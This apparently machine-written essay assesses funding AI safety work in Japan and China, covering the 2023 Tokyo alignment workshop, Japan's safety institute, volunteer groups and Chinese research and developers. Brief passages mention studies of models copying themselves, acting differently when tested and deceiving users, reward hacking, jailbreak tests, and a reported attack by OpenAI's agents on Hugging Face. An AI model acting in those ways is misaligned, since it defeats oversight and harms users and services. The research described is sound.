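Soviet leaders were hard to convince. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the problem with missile defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin objected that defensive weapons protect people and offensive ones kill them. Five years later, his government signed a treaty that limited each country to two defended sites with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

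The idea was never as neglected at home as the reimport argument requires. McNamara believed it, and its supporters were influential, but they kept losing. In September 1967 he had to announce a limited missile defence anyway, and in 1969 a revised version survived the Senate by a single vote.

Soviet agreement helped American opponents of missile defences answer an objection they couldn't have answered at home. A senator could accept that the defences were dangerous and still refuse to give them up while Moscow kept building its own. That objection became much weaker once the Soviets were willing to accept limits too. The foreign endorsement didn't itself make the idea more persuasive. If anything, the experiment with the disarmament plan suggests that a Soviet endorsement made the argument less popular with the American public.

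It is also unclear how much Pugwash mattered. The Soviets had good reason to limit missile defences even if no American scientist had talked to them, because the US had better technology and might have won a race to build such systems. Adler and Evangelista both argue that scientists' ideas contributed to the treaty, but a historian who thinks that governments mainly follow their interests can explain it without those ideas.

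Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about aims. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that in the 1980s the Reagan and Bush administrations kept the language of "strategic stability" but changed its content to favour the US in negotiations with the Soviet Union. The shared vocabulary probably made those talks easier, but it did not show that either side had persuaded the other. American and Chinese officials who both say they want "safe AI" may also have different aims.

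The ABM case is still useful to a funder because some proposals for AI also depend on a rival's agreement. An American company or government may refuse to slow down or accept inspections unless its Chinese rivals do too, so it matters a great deal whether Chinese scientists and officials accept the reasons for these measures. This is an argument for outreach to China, but it doesn't extend to Japan, which has no frontier developer to restrain and so can't offer the United States reciprocal limits as the Soviets did in 1972.

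### The ideas nobody remembers

The histories of American advisers in postwar Japan and American scientists at Pugwash are both famous because the ideas came back to the United States. The advisers and scientists presented many ideas, and no one has a list of those that foreigners adopted but Americans kept ignoring.

Even such a list wouldn't be enough, because neglected ideas sometimes succeed at home without first catching on abroad. Suppose 100 neglected American ideas took hold in Japan and 5 of them later succeeded in the US. If 5 out of every 100 similar ideas that never spread abroad also succeeded in the US, taking hold in Japan would have made no difference. Deming's methods might have revived in America anyway once any competitor, foreign or domestic, started selling better cars.

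The two cases show that ideas can return from abroad to a better reception. They also suggest looking for a practical reason for people at home to pay attention, since both cases had one. Ford was losing customers, and the US government needed a Soviet signature.

### Pizza and boomerangs

The pizza effect, which the anthropologist Agehananda Bharati described in 1970, resembles the reimport argument but works differently. As he told it, pizza was a plain food in southern Italy until Italian emigrants in America made it more elaborate, and it then returned to Italy with a higher status. His main interest was Hinduism, and he thought some Indians had come to value yoga and certain gurus more after Westerners took them up.

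In these examples, Italians and Indians were impressed by approval from richer and more powerful countries. With alignment, Americans would mostly be hearing approval from countries with less prestige in AI than their own. Respect for a country's work in another field, such as Japanese trains, may not make an American engineer care what its professors think about language models.

The pizza effect also changes the idea. If alignment became popular in Japan as a way to make customer-service robots more polite, it might return to the US with a better reputation but without its focus on the risks that worried people in Berkeley.

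The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described the boomerang pattern in their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*. When a government won't listen to a group of its own citizens, the group appeals to allies abroad, who get their own governments or international organisations to put pressure on the group's government. For example, Argentine human rights groups in the 1970s couldn't persuade the military government to stop kidnapping people, but their reports helped persuade the US to cut military aid to Argentina.

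The Argentine generals faced a penalty, and they could dislike human rights as much as before. Americans' belief in the idea didn't make it more convincing to them. The reimport argument depends on people changing their minds, while a boomerang only has to change their behavior.

For alignment, a boomerang might start with American researchers who fail to get a testing requirement through Congress and explain it to European officials instead. If the European Union then required the tests for any model sold there, American companies might run them on every model rather than keep two versions. This plan needs a foreign government whose market is too valuable for the companies to give up, and people who know how to write regulations. A funder following the reimport argument would pay for academics instead, and could easily choose the wrong country as well as the wrong people.

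### Has any alignment idea made the trip?

There doesn't seem to be any alignment idea that people in the US or UK neglected, researchers elsewhere developed, and frontier developers then took more seriously because it came from abroad. A few cases come close, but each seems to lack at least one of these steps.

One case began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. In 2023 a group at Peking University published Safe RLHF, which scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately so that a model can't make up for a dangerous answer by being very helpful. The group had taken an American and British idea, developed it, and published the result in English. But the original method was already standard at the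 leading American companies, so it didn't need a better reception abroad. There is also no sign that Safe RLHF was better received because it was Chinese.

A training method from the Chinese company DeepSeek came back much faster. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with each other, which simplifies an algorithm that OpenAI published in 2017. Researchers in the US took it up widely after DeepSeek used it to train R1, a model whose strong results got worldwide attention in January 2025. The method improves models' reasoning and isn't alignment research, but its adoption shows that the American habit of overlooking Chinese papers can disappear within weeks when a result is impressive and easy to check.

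*Emergent Misalignment* had a similar advantage, since OpenAI's researchers could check the effect themselves. Its authors' locations in Warsaw and Toronto don't seem to have helped or hurt its reception.

The lack of a complete round trip is only weak evidence against the reimport argument. The Tokyo workshop was held in 2023, and even the argument against missile defence took most of a decade to return. Alignment has also become much less strange to American researchers since then, so a detour abroad can improve its reception less. And an American professor who changed her mind after reading a Japanese paper might not tell anyone.

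A funder could test the untested part, whether American researchers receive an argument better when it comes from abroad, for much less than an office in Tokyo would cost. Four researchers, one each at a Berkeley non-profit, Stanford, the University of Tokyo and Tsinghua University in Beijing, could agree to put their names to the same short paper on an alignment argument that most engineers don't know. Each of several hundred American machine-learning researchers would then receive it from one of the four, chosen at random. The funder would record who opened the full text and ask them later whether they found the argument convincing.

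If Tokyo did better than Stanford, being foreign would have helped. If both did equally well and better than the Berkeley non-profit, readers would prefer to hear about alignment from someone outside the movement, who could be an American professor. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that they needed 429 participants in each field to detect a modest difference among three groups, so four groups would need around 500. An effect too small to detect with that sample would also be too small to justify paying for research in Tokyo rather than in the United States.

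## Reports from outreach in Japan, 2023 to 2026

Japan is a good case study because its outreach can be followed from the start to the present. The organisers of the March 2023 Tokyo workshop recorded what they had hoped for and what happened, and another organiser in Tokyo assessed the field in 2026. In between, Japan gained several alignment groups and a government institute, but the groups can pay very few people.

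### The conference of March 2023

Conjecture and Araya organized a workshop called the Japan AI Alignment Conference with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. They wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers and to let Western researchers hear different ideas from Japan. *JAC2023 Agenda* sets aside half an hour on the first morning for an introduction to alignment and another half hour for Japanese participants to present their own safety research.

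According to *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem*, the organisers' best hope was that Japanese researchers would start a conversation about alignment and keep it going themselves. A middling result would be to meet two or three sharp researchers who wanted to work on the problem. Sixty-five people took part (21 from the West, 27 from Japan, and 17 online), far more than planned, and the organisers turned several others away.

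Preparing the conference took half of one employee's time and a tenth of another's for about three months, or a little under two months of work in total, plus some of the researchers' time. The 21 Western visitors spent a total of 42 days there, not counting flights. Some were experienced alignment researchers, so the visitors' time may well have been worth more than the time spent on preparation.

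In a survey after the conference, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they knew more about alignment than before, and most respondents felt some urgency about it and wanted to shift their research towards it. Western participants gave lower ratings, and one did not find the conference helpful at all. The organisers doubted that anyone who already knew the subject had made progress on their research ideas.

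What participants did after the conference is better evidence than their feedback, since guests tend to be polite about a free weekend. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time, and Conjecture began talking to two others about projects. Participants set up a Slack channel that soon had nearly 150 members, more than half of whom can't have been at the conference. Some participants started translating texts. Others planned to apply for grants, though a few went home unsure where to apply.

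The organisers thought this evidence fitted two futures. In World A, a few students and companies would chat about alignment without adding anything to the field. In World B, the conversations would grow and lead to valuable research. They wrote that Conjecture probably shouldn't hold more events like this one if they were in World A.

### Why the arguments were hard to get across

Some of the problems were ordinary communication problems. Everyone at the conference spoke English, but some were less comfortable with it than others, and the talk that introduced alignment was too fast and too technical. The word "alignment" also translated poorly into Japanese, which made it harder to understand what a "misaligned" system would be.

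The organisers also found Japan more optimistic about technology than the West, with a strong intuition that AI would live in harmony with people. They thought that Buddhist and Shinto ideas led some people to expect that superintelligent AI would be conscious, and would be aligned without anyone working on it. A senior researcher at RIKEN, a large national research institute, told the conference that controlling a superintelligence was obviously impossible, but that living alongside one seemed possible.

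This researcher already agreed with the most pessimistic people in Berkeley about control, so another hour on why it is difficult would have been wasted. The researcher disagreed with them about what would happen once nobody controlled the system, and a speaker who had known this could have asked why such a system would leave room for people.

Kadoi asked in 2023 how to promote alignment in Japan, and returned to the question about a year and a half later. Many people there, including Kadoi, hoped for the friendly relationship with AI depicted in some animated science fiction, and wanted to know how AI and humanity could flourish together. By then Hiroshi Yamakawa, Yusuke Hayashi and Yoshinori Okamoto had proposed a research field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which studies how people could adapt and survive once superintelligent AI has the dominant influence over the world. A funder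 who pays for alignment research in Tokyo might get some of this work instead. It could be something Western researchers have overlooked, or a subject other than alignment, since it concerns a world in which developers no longer decide what AI does.

*Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes a similar observation about the law. The EU requires human oversight of high-risk AI and Japan doesn't, which the paper attributes to a greater Japanese acceptance of a "horizontal relationship" between humans and AI. But Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties of its own and leaves most risks to existing laws, so the missing rule may only reflect a preference for light regulation. The US has no general federal rule of this kind either, so the lack of one needn't reflect Shinto beliefs.

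None of these observers compared a sample of Japanese researchers with one from another country, and they disagree about what the culture implies. Esa Koskinen, a volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, also sees techno-optimism and an interest in machine consciousness, but he thinks Japanese people value caution too and would be easier to win over than people in most Western countries.

Several people in Tokyo thought the style of argument mattered more. A New York lawyer who had lived there for twelve years and helped found AI Safety Tokyo had a "hunch" that abstract arguments, which go from a small chance of a very specific disaster to an urgent need to prevent it, would never catch on in Japan. He preferred to start from a very high chance of social disruption and conclude that people urgently need to gather information. He admitted that the claim needed much more support, and suspected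 that it applied to most of the world. An attendee of the conference agreed. This person had met nobody there who had worked on aircraft, nuclear power or other systems that can kill people when they fail, and thought that a country known for avoiding risk would listen to arguments based on such experience.

An organiser could test this cheaply by presenting each version to half of an audience. However, the two arguments lead to different conclusions. An official who accepts the lawyer's version will want to gather information, and may feel that a body which collects reports and writes guidelines has dealt with the problem. Japan's government institute spent its first two years doing roughly this work.

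### The government institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) opened in February 2024 inside a government IT agency. Twelve ministries and agencies help run it. In an early overview, J-AISI (2025) described itself as "not an R&D organization" and said its staff came mainly on loan from companies and ministries.

Most of J-AISI's published work is for businesses. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) includes guides to evaluating AI systems, attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, managing data and appointing a chief AI officer. J-AISI also tested models in several languages with institutes from other countries, and signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. J-AISI's definition of AI safety covers fairness, privacy, security and transparency, but doesn't mention people losing control of AI.

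The government was dissatisfied with this record. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, says that the institute lacked the staff and money to evaluate models itself and had ended up making only guides for companies. It credits NEC and other contractors with one testing tool that J-AISI had released under its own name.

J-AISI has since received ¥380 million (about $2.4 million) in the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year and ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in the next one. Some of the money will fund research on how to test frontier models before release. But the ¥8.8 billion is only about 2% of the more than ¥400 billion that the prime minister said the government had set aside for AI. J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, some of them part-time. The Cabinet Office plans to have 60 within a year and 100 within three, and in December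 2025 the prime minister asked for 200, to match the British institute. In the draft, J-AISI's purpose is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

In July 2026 the cabinet told officials to expand J-AISI's capabilities substantially because of the danger of cyberattacks from models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. The Japanese government was thus responding to a concrete threat, as the lawyer might have predicted, although the same threat alarmed governments that aren't known for disliking abstract arguments.

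### The volunteer groups

Outside government, many people in Japan work on AI safety, but very few get paid for it. The following figures are estimates from *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* (Koskinen, 2026).

| Group | What it does | People | Funding for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiba AI Lab | Technical research | about 35 researchers | almost none |
| Independent researchers | Technical and governance research | about 25 | almost none |
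| AI Safety Tokyo | Seminars, conferences, governance | 6 board members | almost none |
| AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) | Talks, mainly for researchers | 6 board members | almost none |
| AGI Hub | Informing the public about AI risk | 4 board members | $1,250 a month for one employee |
| TARA Tokyo | A technical course | 3 part-time teaching assistants | about half a full-time job |
| Other groups | Student chapters, translation, events | about 25 volunteers | almost none |

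The rows add up to 104 people, but the true number is probably lower because some people belong to several groups. One engineer, for example, does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches ARENA, the curriculum that TARA Tokyo uses. Koskinen counts the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid jobs across all the groups.

The groups held about 80 events in the past year, and Shiba AI Lab has presented work at ICML and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. The conversation has clearly grown, as it was supposed to in World B. It is harder to tell whether the research is valuable, because acceptance at ICML shows that the work is competent but not that anyone at a frontier developer uses it.

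### How much the conference caused

Much of this has causes other than the weekend conference in Tokyo in March 2023. AI safety meetings in Japan go back to 2018, and AI Safety Tokyo started in January 2023, two months before the conference. The Cabinet Office traces J-AISI to the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida the following month. South Korea, Canada and Singapore, which the conference is unlikely to have influenced, also had institutes by January 2025.

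ALIGN has the closest link to the conference. Ryota Kanai, the Araya chief executive who helped organise it, later listed ALIGN among his affiliations for a research talk. Takahashi (2024), in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, spoke on ALIGN's behalf and listed posts at RIKEN, Keio University and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese AI research group. The conference organisers had named all three institutions as participants. But these people worked in the same field in the same country, and might well have founded something like ALIGN without Conjecture's help.

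The timing makes it even harder to separate causes. ChatGPT had come out less than four months before the conference, and interest in AI was rising everywhere. Other people were also organising events. For example, AI Safety 東京's *ALIFE 2023* advertises an alignment workshop in Sapporo that year, run by people with no connection to the Tokyo group. Araya might have hired its researcher even without the conference, since it was already willing to co-host an event on alignment.

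The conference probably introduced some of ALIGN's founders to alignment or to each other, and may have caused ALIGN to start some months earlier. That would be well worth two months of an organiser's work, but less clearly worth a weekend and two long flights for each of the Western researchers, who learned little.

### The case for $2.1 million

Koskinen spent about 120 hours going through the finances and grant applications of Japanese groups. He concluded that they could use another $2.1 million in 2027 to hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff. He directs one of the groups and acknowledges that he would gain from such a grant. He has published the spreadsheet behind his estimates so that others can check them.

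He expects the money to raise the number of full-time jobs from 2.5 to 44. At his figure of $60,000 per person, the extra jobs would cost about $2.5 million, before any spending on offices or computing. Presumably some people would earn less than average or start partway through the year, which would help explain the totals.

He gets to $60,000 by taking ¥6.5 million, or $40,000, as the average salary of a mid-career researcher in Japan and adding 50% for taxes, insurance and other employment costs. For the US, he starts from job advertisements that offer entry-level researchers $80,000 to $110,000. Adding 30% gives $105,000 to $140,000, so an American researcher would cost 1.8 to 2.3 times as much.

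He compares experienced people in Japan with beginners in the US, which understates the saving. But the Japanese figure seems to be for researchers in general, while the American one is for AI safety. A good machine-learning engineer in Tokyo can probably earn far more than $40,000 at a company. If she required a salary of $70,000, adding the 50% would bring her cost to $105,000, the bottom of his American range. The 50% looks high, though, because compulsory social insurance costs Japanese employers only about 15% of pay.

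The comparison also depends on a weak yen. Koskinen's figures imply a rate of about 162 yen to the dollar. At 110, roughly the rate in 2021, the same Japanese researcher would cost $89,000, and an American one only 1.2 to 1.6 times as much. Other expenses, such as computing and travel, are the same in both countries. If they add $30,000 a year per researcher, Koskinen's ratio falls to between 1.5 and 1.9 even at today's rate.

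So Tokyo is probably cheaper, but by less than half for the people a funder would most want to hire. Value for money also depends on how much they get done. Thirty-five researchers starting at about the same time would need supervisors, and a field with 2.5 paid jobs can't have many.

### Twenty-five applications

People close to Koskinen made 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and won only tiny grants for hiring venues. This could be because foreign funders neglect Japan, or because of bad luck or weak applications. At the Alignment Project's 7.5% success rate, 20 to 25 average applications would all fail between 14% and 21% of the time. At a fund that accepts one in five, they would all fail about 1% of the time or less. The funders' reasons for rejecting the applications would help explain the result more than the number of rejections does.

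Koskinen collected the applicants' own explanations. Getting a grant from a Western funder can take 50 to 200 hours of work. Many people know only of Coefficient Giving and the Long-Term Future Fund. Some had plans that weren't clear enough, and some can't accept foreign money for visa, tax or banking reasons.

His solution is a Japanese non-profit that would apply for money abroad and pass it on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If they each apply once to the non-profit, and it applies to the five funders, the total is 25. The non-profit would know the applicants, and could legally pay people whom an American foundation can't. But if its five applications failed, all 20 people would get nothing. The field is also very small, so the non-profit's staff would be choosing among their friends, and a funder might insist that an outsider share the decisions.

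### Who leaves

Koskinen knows about a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, did independent safety research for six months or so, found no funding and left the field. He has talked to roughly a third of the people in Japanese AI safety, so he guesses that the total is two to four times as high, or about 25 to 50. Some had been through MATS or a similar programme, which makes their departure a greater loss.

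They are a greater loss to research than to outreach. Paying a Canadian engineer to stay in Tokyo may buy good research at a fair price, but it doesn't give Japan another person who can explain alignment to an official in Japanese. A funder who wants more such people should ask how many native speakers have left, which Koskinen doesn't say.

The best-known outreach project to leave Japan is the Technical AI Safety conference, which AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, an AI company, ran in Tokyo in 2024. In *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well*, Blaine (2024) writes that its goals included showing Japanese researchers new to the field how people do technical safety research and letting established researchers share ideas. AI Safety Tokyo hosted the conference again in 2025. In 2026 Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held it in Oxford.

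Koskinen takes some pride in the move to Oxford, since the conference was good enough for Noeon Research to pitch it there, but he also blames the move on the lack of funded groups in Tokyo. His explanation is plausible, though Oxford has so many more safety researchers that the conference might have moved anyway. Established researchers lost little and may have gained something, but a curious doctoral student at Keio who could have taken a train to the conference would now have to fly to England.

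Koskinen's contacts won grants only for venues. A venue grant pays for one weekend, and afterwards nobody in Tokyo has a job that includes planning the next event. A funder who wants an annual conference to stay in Tokyo would do better to pay a local organiser for three years.

### Whether money is the main problem

Ajay, a research engineer at the Tokyo company Citadel AI, replied to Koskinen in *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, arguing that money will achieve nothing until Japan decides which part of AI safety it wants to be good at. Singapore chose methods for testing and verifying AI systems, and in July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI opened its first office abroad there. South Korea's institute tests the country's own models every six months. Ajay sees no clear career in Japan for a talented researcher, even if rent is cheap.

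Ajay's employer, Citadel AI, has a contract with J-AISI and the Cabinet Office to build a system for evaluating frontier models. He therefore knows the institute firsthand, but his company would also profit if Japan specialised in testing. He concedes that Singapore's choice may not have caused FAR.AI's decision. He is right that 35 researchers without a shared problem could easily produce unrelated papers. But working out a strategy takes time, and nearly everyone in Tokyo who might do it is a volunteer with another job.

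J-AISI is trying to double its staff in a city where about 60 safety researchers can't find paid work. It says that limits on civil servants' pay make hiring difficult and that its many layers of oversight slow it down. It may also have little use for researchers who don't read Japanese, and the Cabinet Office wants to use security clearances, which could exclude many foreigners. Koskinen adds that J-AISI makes no grants, that small contracts involve too much paperwork, and that many of its leaders still work as executives at large technology companies. The director, Akiko Murakami, does have a second job, according to J-AISI (2026), but at the insurance group Sompo rather than a technology company. Citadel AI's contract shows that people who care about alignment can get funding from the institute by working for a company.

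Officials may also be easier to interest than they were in 2023. Koskinen says that Japanese politicians and the public have hardly heard of the risks from AI, and that many decision-makers would like to learn more but lack material in Japanese, a gap that machine translation only partly fills. Ajay, however, points to a major newspaper's front-page story in July 2026 about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

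Koskinen thinks that persuading J-AISI or the Cabinet Office to support alignment work would take a great many one-to-one meetings. He knows nobody who would do this as a volunteer, but he knows people who would do it for pay. By his figures, one of them would cost about $60,000 a year. If that person could move even 1% of J-AISI's latest budget to alignment, that would be more than half a million dollars. The funder would also learn within a year or two whether Japanese officials listen.

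## Reports from China, where frontier developers already exist

Most alignment work in Tokyo can only reduce risk by influencing somebody in another country, but a researcher in Beijing may live a few subway stops from a company that trains some of the world's strongest models. One such company, Moonshot AI, launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of models, behind two of Anthropic's. It also costs much less to run than the leading American models, and anyone can download and modify it.

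Because anyone can download K3, what Moonshot does before a launch matters in every country. If Anthropic finds a criminal using Claude to hack hospitals, it can close the account, but Moonshot can't take K3 back from someone who has downloaded it. That person can also retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Protections are most likely to last if developers build them in early, for example by keeping instructions for making pathogens out of the training data. Funders therefore have good reason to care whether the engineers who train Chinese models know about alignment, even though those models are some months behind the best American ones.

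Chinese regulation mostly applies to the service that a company offers, not to the model. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, describes the reasoning in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Models as large as K3 don't run on laptops, so regulators concentrate on the businesses that host them. K3 would take up about 1.4 terabytes even at four bits per parameter, so a troubled teenager couldn't run it at home, but a criminal group could run it on rented servers.

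Labenz also thinks Chinese officials feel safe about open release because they could remove a dangerous model from use inside China. They could tell cloud providers to stop hosting it, and perhaps find unregistered operators by their electricity use. No other government has enough control to do this, so the release would be permanent outside China.

Chinese companies may stop releasing their best models, although they have commercial reasons to continue. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can still sell access to K3, and that wide use gives the company influence even though it lacks the hardware to serve every user. But in July 2026 China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight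 Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe an emerging policy under which companies would release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. New export controls followed by October, though a headline in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* called them "not the end of open weight".

If the strongest models do stay in China, they will be harder for foreigners to misuse but also harder for them to test. Safety researchers in Beijing and Shanghai could then have access that researchers in Berkeley lack.

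### Counting the papers

Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, tests models and keeps a database of Chinese papers on frontier safety. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 such papers a month over the six months to spring 2024 and named 11 research groups that had written a substantial portion of them. Labenz, citing the database, reports that output rose from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026.

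He describes this as a more than tenfold rise. Much of it came early, when the numbers were tiny. Since spring 2024, output has grown by a factor of three to four, while safety research was also expanding in most countries.

The 2024 count covers technical work such as making a language model forget dangerous knowledge, preventing misuse in biology and chemistry, and testing models for "power-seeking". This is much narrower than ETO's definition of safety. ETO's 6,772 Chinese articles from 2019 to 2024 average 94 a month, about six times Concordia's monthly count at the end of that period. Concordia's figures are therefore the better guide to alignment research, although they include work on misuse.

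A funder should check the figure of 50 to 60 against Concordia's own July 2026 report before relying on it, and see whether the counting rules have changed. A more thorough search, or a decision to include papers with a single Chinese co-author, would raise the count even if no more research had been done. Labenz's figure for the United States and other English-speaking countries is only an estimate of 50 to a few hundred a month, so China could be roughly level with them or far behind.

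Counting papers also doesn't show whether they add new ideas. Labenz found Chinese studies that closely match individual Western papers, including tests of whether models can copy themselves, behave differently when they notice a test, or deceive users. Repeating such experiments on Chinese models is useful because the results may differ and Chinese engineers may take them more seriously, but a repeated experiment adds less to the field than a paper that opens new questions.

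One talk in Shanghai addressed the problem of open release. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. The speakers proposed concentrating hazardous knowledge in particular experts, so that a developer could switch them off or remove them. Someone who downloaded the model would then have to teach it the missing knowledge, which is harder than training it to stop refusing.

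Labenz thought the Chinese team had independently arrived at an idea much like one that the American company AE Studio was developing with Anthropic. Their independence is hard to establish because an earlier paper behind the American work had been public since 2024. He also heard that a large Chinese technology company had an AI agent that read American safety discussions every day and wrote a report on them.

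### How China got a safety association

The China AI Safety and Development Association launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media and party documents.

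Concern about catastrophic risk from AI arose partly within China. Some Chinese scientists were worried by the late 2010s, and in 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control. The body's chair was Xue Lan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who also advises China's cabinet.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came from abroad. Britain invited China to its November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park despite objections, and Britain and the United States announced their own institutes there. The following June, the US-based researcher Max Tegmark spoke on a panel in Beijing, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to the idea of a Chinese institute. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", without specifying which risks it should cover. Groups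 in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute. The resulting association is a network of existing institutions, so the government didn't have to choose between them.

Foreigners thus supplied a model and an occasion to copy it, while well-connected people in China did the persuading. These included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed them mainly to get a seat in international talks. If so, the association depended on foreign governments holding such talks and inviting China. The people interviewed may also have exaggerated their own role, as founders tend to.

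The association is much weaker than its name suggests. When Singer and colleagues wrote about it in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. The British institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. The association doesn't test models, although several of its members do. Its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

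### Concordia, Shanghai and Tsinghua

Of the Chinese organisations, Concordia AI most resembles a Western AI safety group. One of its staff helped write the first International AI Safety Report, and in February 2026 it co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford groups, alongside the Munich Security Conference. Its domestic work includes a public website in Chinese and English that scores 47 Chinese and foreign models for capability and safety. In spring 2026 its newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced seven new staff, while McAleese lists it as having only eight people in 2025.

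Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI safety, including the paper counts and most of the policy news in English, comes from one organisation, Concordia. It has been frank about bad results, but it would lose some of its purpose if Chinese safety work looked hopeless. A second, independent count of papers would be useful.

The Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed research institute, shows more domestic initiative. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed the "45-degree line": on a plot of safety against capability, a model should rise at the same rate on both. Labenz found that Chinese models were visibly below the line and that few people there disputed it. The lab is also influenced by foreign work. A 2025 paper with Zhou as senior author cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a largely Western research agenda, in its first paragraph.

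Zhou can also reach developers in a way that few Western researchers can. In March 2026, TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, set up a working group on AI safety and made him its chair. At the group's first meeting, he called for anticipating frontier risks and for countries to recognise each other's test results. One of his deputies comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

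In July 2026, Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao leads, opened an AI safety hub. Labenz attended the launch and heard speakers say they hoped the hub would become like Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. The founding board includes a European professor who is moving to Beijing, and the hub plans to send students abroad and host foreign residents. Slides at the launch credited METR, Redwood Research and other Western organisations. The foreign influence was obvious, but the organisers had chosen which examples to follow, and the university housed the hub.

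### What the developers do

Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the best American ones. Labenz agrees, but argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the difference and that the other American companies look much more like the Chinese ones. Concordia's scores put the models in this order, as do FAR.AI's tests of how easily people can get models to ignore their safety training. Still, FAR.AI found Chinese models easier to break than Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok, so a gap remains even without OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic sponsored the podcast episode, which is a reason for caution about its high ranking there.

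In its May 2026 headlines, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control, the area closest to alignment, stagnated. In its August headlines, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The companies have promised more than they have delivered. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, committed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish a framework defining the risks it would act on, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed the same commitments later. Labenz reports that the Chinese signatories never published their frameworks. His best guess is that Chinese companies and officials see setting standards as the government's job. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed a domestic version of the commitments, and 13 signed another on AI agents in February 2026. About half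 of the ten companies Labenz considered publish safety evaluations.

By autumn the companies seemed to be doing more. Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Kimi's developer was restricting the model's use for cyberattacks. It also reported that DeepSeek was trying to stop agents from "reward hacking", which means scoring well in training without doing the intended task. None of this proves that the measures work, but alignment researchers can now contact engineers in ByteDance's safety department.

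The government can make companies act. For about six months in 2023 it stopped them from launching their chatbots while it wrote standards, and companies that offer AI services are in contact with the internet regulator weekly or even daily. In February 2026 a state-backed testing institute, CAICT, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these. According to AI Safety in China, a think tank with state ties had earlier ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A researcher might do more good by changing that ranking than by writing another paper.

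We know more about how Chinese safety work is funded than about how much funding it gets. The US has many small non-profits where a few people with an unusual idea can persuade a rich donor to support them for years. Labenz found no such sector in China, where universities do the equivalent work and the researchers have ordinary academic careers. An academic system can support a lot of research, but it is probably worse at supporting a young researcher whose idea no professor likes. Concordia's October 2026 newsletter covered domestic safety funding, among other subjects, and a funder should get an up-to-date total before deciding what is missing.

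### The talks between governments

The US and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who hoped to get American export controls lifted (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Later that year, the two countries agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but they held no further formal talks on AI risk for two years.

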